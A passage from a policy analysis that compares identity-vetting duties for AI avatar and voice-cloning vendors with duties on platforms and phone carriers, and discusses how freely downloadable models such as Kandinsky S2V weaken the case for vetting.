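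| India's rules | Platforms and generation tools | Label and source system; user's identity on a lawful request | At generation, then after a violation | Users whose identity nobody collected | In force since February 2026 |
| Digital Services Act trader checks | Marketplaces | Seller's identity | Before the first sale | Anyone not selling there | In force |
| SCAM Act | Platforms that sell advertising | Advertiser's identity | Before an advertisement runs | Unpaid posts; calls | Proposed |
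| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms | Nothing about the uploader | Within 48 hours of a request | Everything except intimate images | In force; removal since May 2026 |
| California AB 853 | Large platforms; sites that host models | Origin data already in the file | When a user views the post | Unmarked files; calls | From January 2027 |
| FCC rules | Phone companies | Account holder behind a call | Before service, and during a traceback | What the caller says; calls through apps | In force |

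### The vendor or the carrier

A vendor can act before anyone has seen the video or heard the voice. In New Hampshire, even a 48-hour removal deadline would have expired at about the time voters went to the polls. A vendor also has the script and often a payment record. For a cloned voice on the phone, or a clip shared in private WhatsApp chats like the Burkina Faso videos, the vendor may be the only company that has the content in readable form.

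Vetting at the vendor can also save work. A platform that closed one of Operation Undercut's accounts still had hundreds to find, but closing one account at a voice vendor might have interrupted every channel, at least until the operators opened another.

Platforms are better placed than vendors to detect deception that comes from a video's setting rather than its words. Synthesia's moderators had only the innocuous House of News scripts, but TikTok and YouTube could see a news logo, a channel with no history, a paying advertiser, an audience in the hundreds of thousands and groups of accounts posting the same clip. To get this information, a vendor would have to search the internet for its customers' videos, which would be expensive and rather intrusive.

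Duties on carriers also work regardless of how the propaganda was made. An advertiser check or a search for coordinated accounts would apply equally to the avatars of House of News and to the human presenters in Venezuela's later campaign.

There is reason to match the vetting duty to the channel that carries the fake. Platforms are better placed than vendors to stop a public campaign with an invented newsroom and a borrowed logo, and advertiser checks would identify whoever pays to spread it. When a fraudster calls one person, neither a platform nor a phone company can tell in time that the voice is false, so the vendor's consent check is the remaining safeguard. Vetting is therefore most useful against frauds that copy a private person's voice, where the alternatives do least.

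Vendor records and phone company records are more useful together, since each led to a different man in the Biden robocall case. No American law requires voice cloning vendors to keep these records.

### Models that need no account

All the arguments for vetting assume that the customer needs a vendor, and *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) weakens that assumption. It presents two avatar models, published on 15 October under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Kandinsky is the model family of Sber, a Russian bank. The user supplies one picture, a recording of speech and a written description of how the person should talk. The model returns a long video in which the lips, head and hands follow the speech. Some test pictures looked like amateur snapshots, so a photo from a social media profile might be enough.

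Twenty annotators compared the larger model with three rivals, two of them commercial services, without knowing which was which. On 80 Russian-language test items, they preferred its lip synchronisation in 54% to 62% of judgements and the rival's in 4% to 15%. It still led on lip synchronisation on about 140 items in many languages, but the annotators preferred HeyGen's Avatar IV for visual quality, natural movement, the look of the mouth and likeness to the original photo. Those differences may not matter much for a clip that people watch once on a phone.

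The cost is small. The faster version of the smaller model needs 43 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data centre chip, to make five seconds of video. A one-minute newscast would take just under nine minutes and cost about 43 cents if the chip rents for $3 an hour. The larger model would take two and a quarter hours to make the same newscast in high definition and cost about $7, less than a month's subscription to HeyGen.

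A voice for the newscast is also available. Resemble AI released a voice cloning model, Chatterbox, for anyone to download, and CMS mentions it as an example of how low the barriers to cloning have become. Consumer Reports found that Resemble's hosted product had one of the two strongest consent checks in its test, but the downloadable model has none. It watermarks its output, but a user who runs the code can remove that step. Another model in Kandinsky's comparison, InfiniteTalk, gives the people in an existing video new words and matching movements. Operation Overload altered videos of academics in much the same way.

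A developer who publishes a model this way cannot close a user's account, review a script or check anyone's identity. Kandinsky users are discouraged in its ethics note from depicting real people without consent and asked to label their videos, but nothing enforces either request. A developer also cannot easily recall a published model. Microsoft, which makes customers apply before they can clone a voice on Azure, released a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. The company withdrew the code within weeks because people were using it in unintended ways, but others had already made copies, which the licence allowed.

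The law applies unevenly to these models. Free and open-source systems still have to meet Article 50, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. A developer who publishes a finished program with an interface would probably have to mark its output, while one who publishes only the model's files might not. Kandinsky's developers released the files, the code to run them and a connection to a popular software library, so a regulator could argue either way. Under the EU's code, open-source developers have to do little more about tampering than tell users in the documentation not to strip the metadata.

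AB 853 takes a more practical route. From January 2027, it bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly providing a generation system that fails to add the required disclosures. Most people download models from a few large sites, so the rule could affect many users without checking any of them. It will not stop someone who removes the watermark afterwards or finds a copy on a foreign site.

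### Testing the reply about hosted tools

Supporters of vetting can reply that propagandists and fraudsters have preferred convenient tools. Almost every tool that investigators have tied to the campaigns and calls was hosted, including Synthesia's avatars and OpenAI's Sora. Flux is a doubtful case because people can also download it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hosted tools are much easier to recognise. A downloaded model often has no public catalogue, classifier or logo to identify it. Suppose that 50 campaigns use hosted tools and 50 use downloaded ones, and that investigators can name the tool in ten of the hosted cases but only one of the others. Hosted tools would then account for ten of the eleven identified cases but only half the misuse. Nobody has named the source of Overload's cloned voices, and a downloaded model is a possible explanation.

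Carpenter's case avoids the problem, because he came forward himself and would have been found out whatever tool he had used. He chose a hosted tool that cost him $1. This is only one case, but campaigns that lost access also provide indirect evidence. After OpenAI and Meta exposed Stop News, its use of AI images fell drastically, even though anyone could download a free image generator. Venezuela's propagandists hired actors. If open-weight models were an easy substitute, operators like these should have switched to them more readily.

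Free avatar models were worse when all of this happened, before October 2026. The remaining advantage of hosted tools is that they need no installation, but AI coding agents can now do much of the installation for a person who describes what they want. People may already be able to do live voice conversion without hosted tools, judging by the NCC Group research that Senator Hassan cited. Some people will also offer open-weight models through websites that don't vet customers. Such a website is a vendor, so a vetting duty would apply to it if it operated within the law's reach.

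The argument for vetting therefore holds for now, mostly against people in a hurry or without technical skills, and it weakens as free tools get easier to use. Those tools also limit how demanding the checks can be. Suppose 100 people misuse a vendor's service and investigators can trace 40 of them through payment records. An identity check might raise the rate to 80%. But if half of the 100 move to downloaded models to avoid it, investigators can still trace only 40, and the vendor no longer sees the scripts of the other 50. The check would then be worth having only if some of those who left gave up altogether or made less convincing clips.
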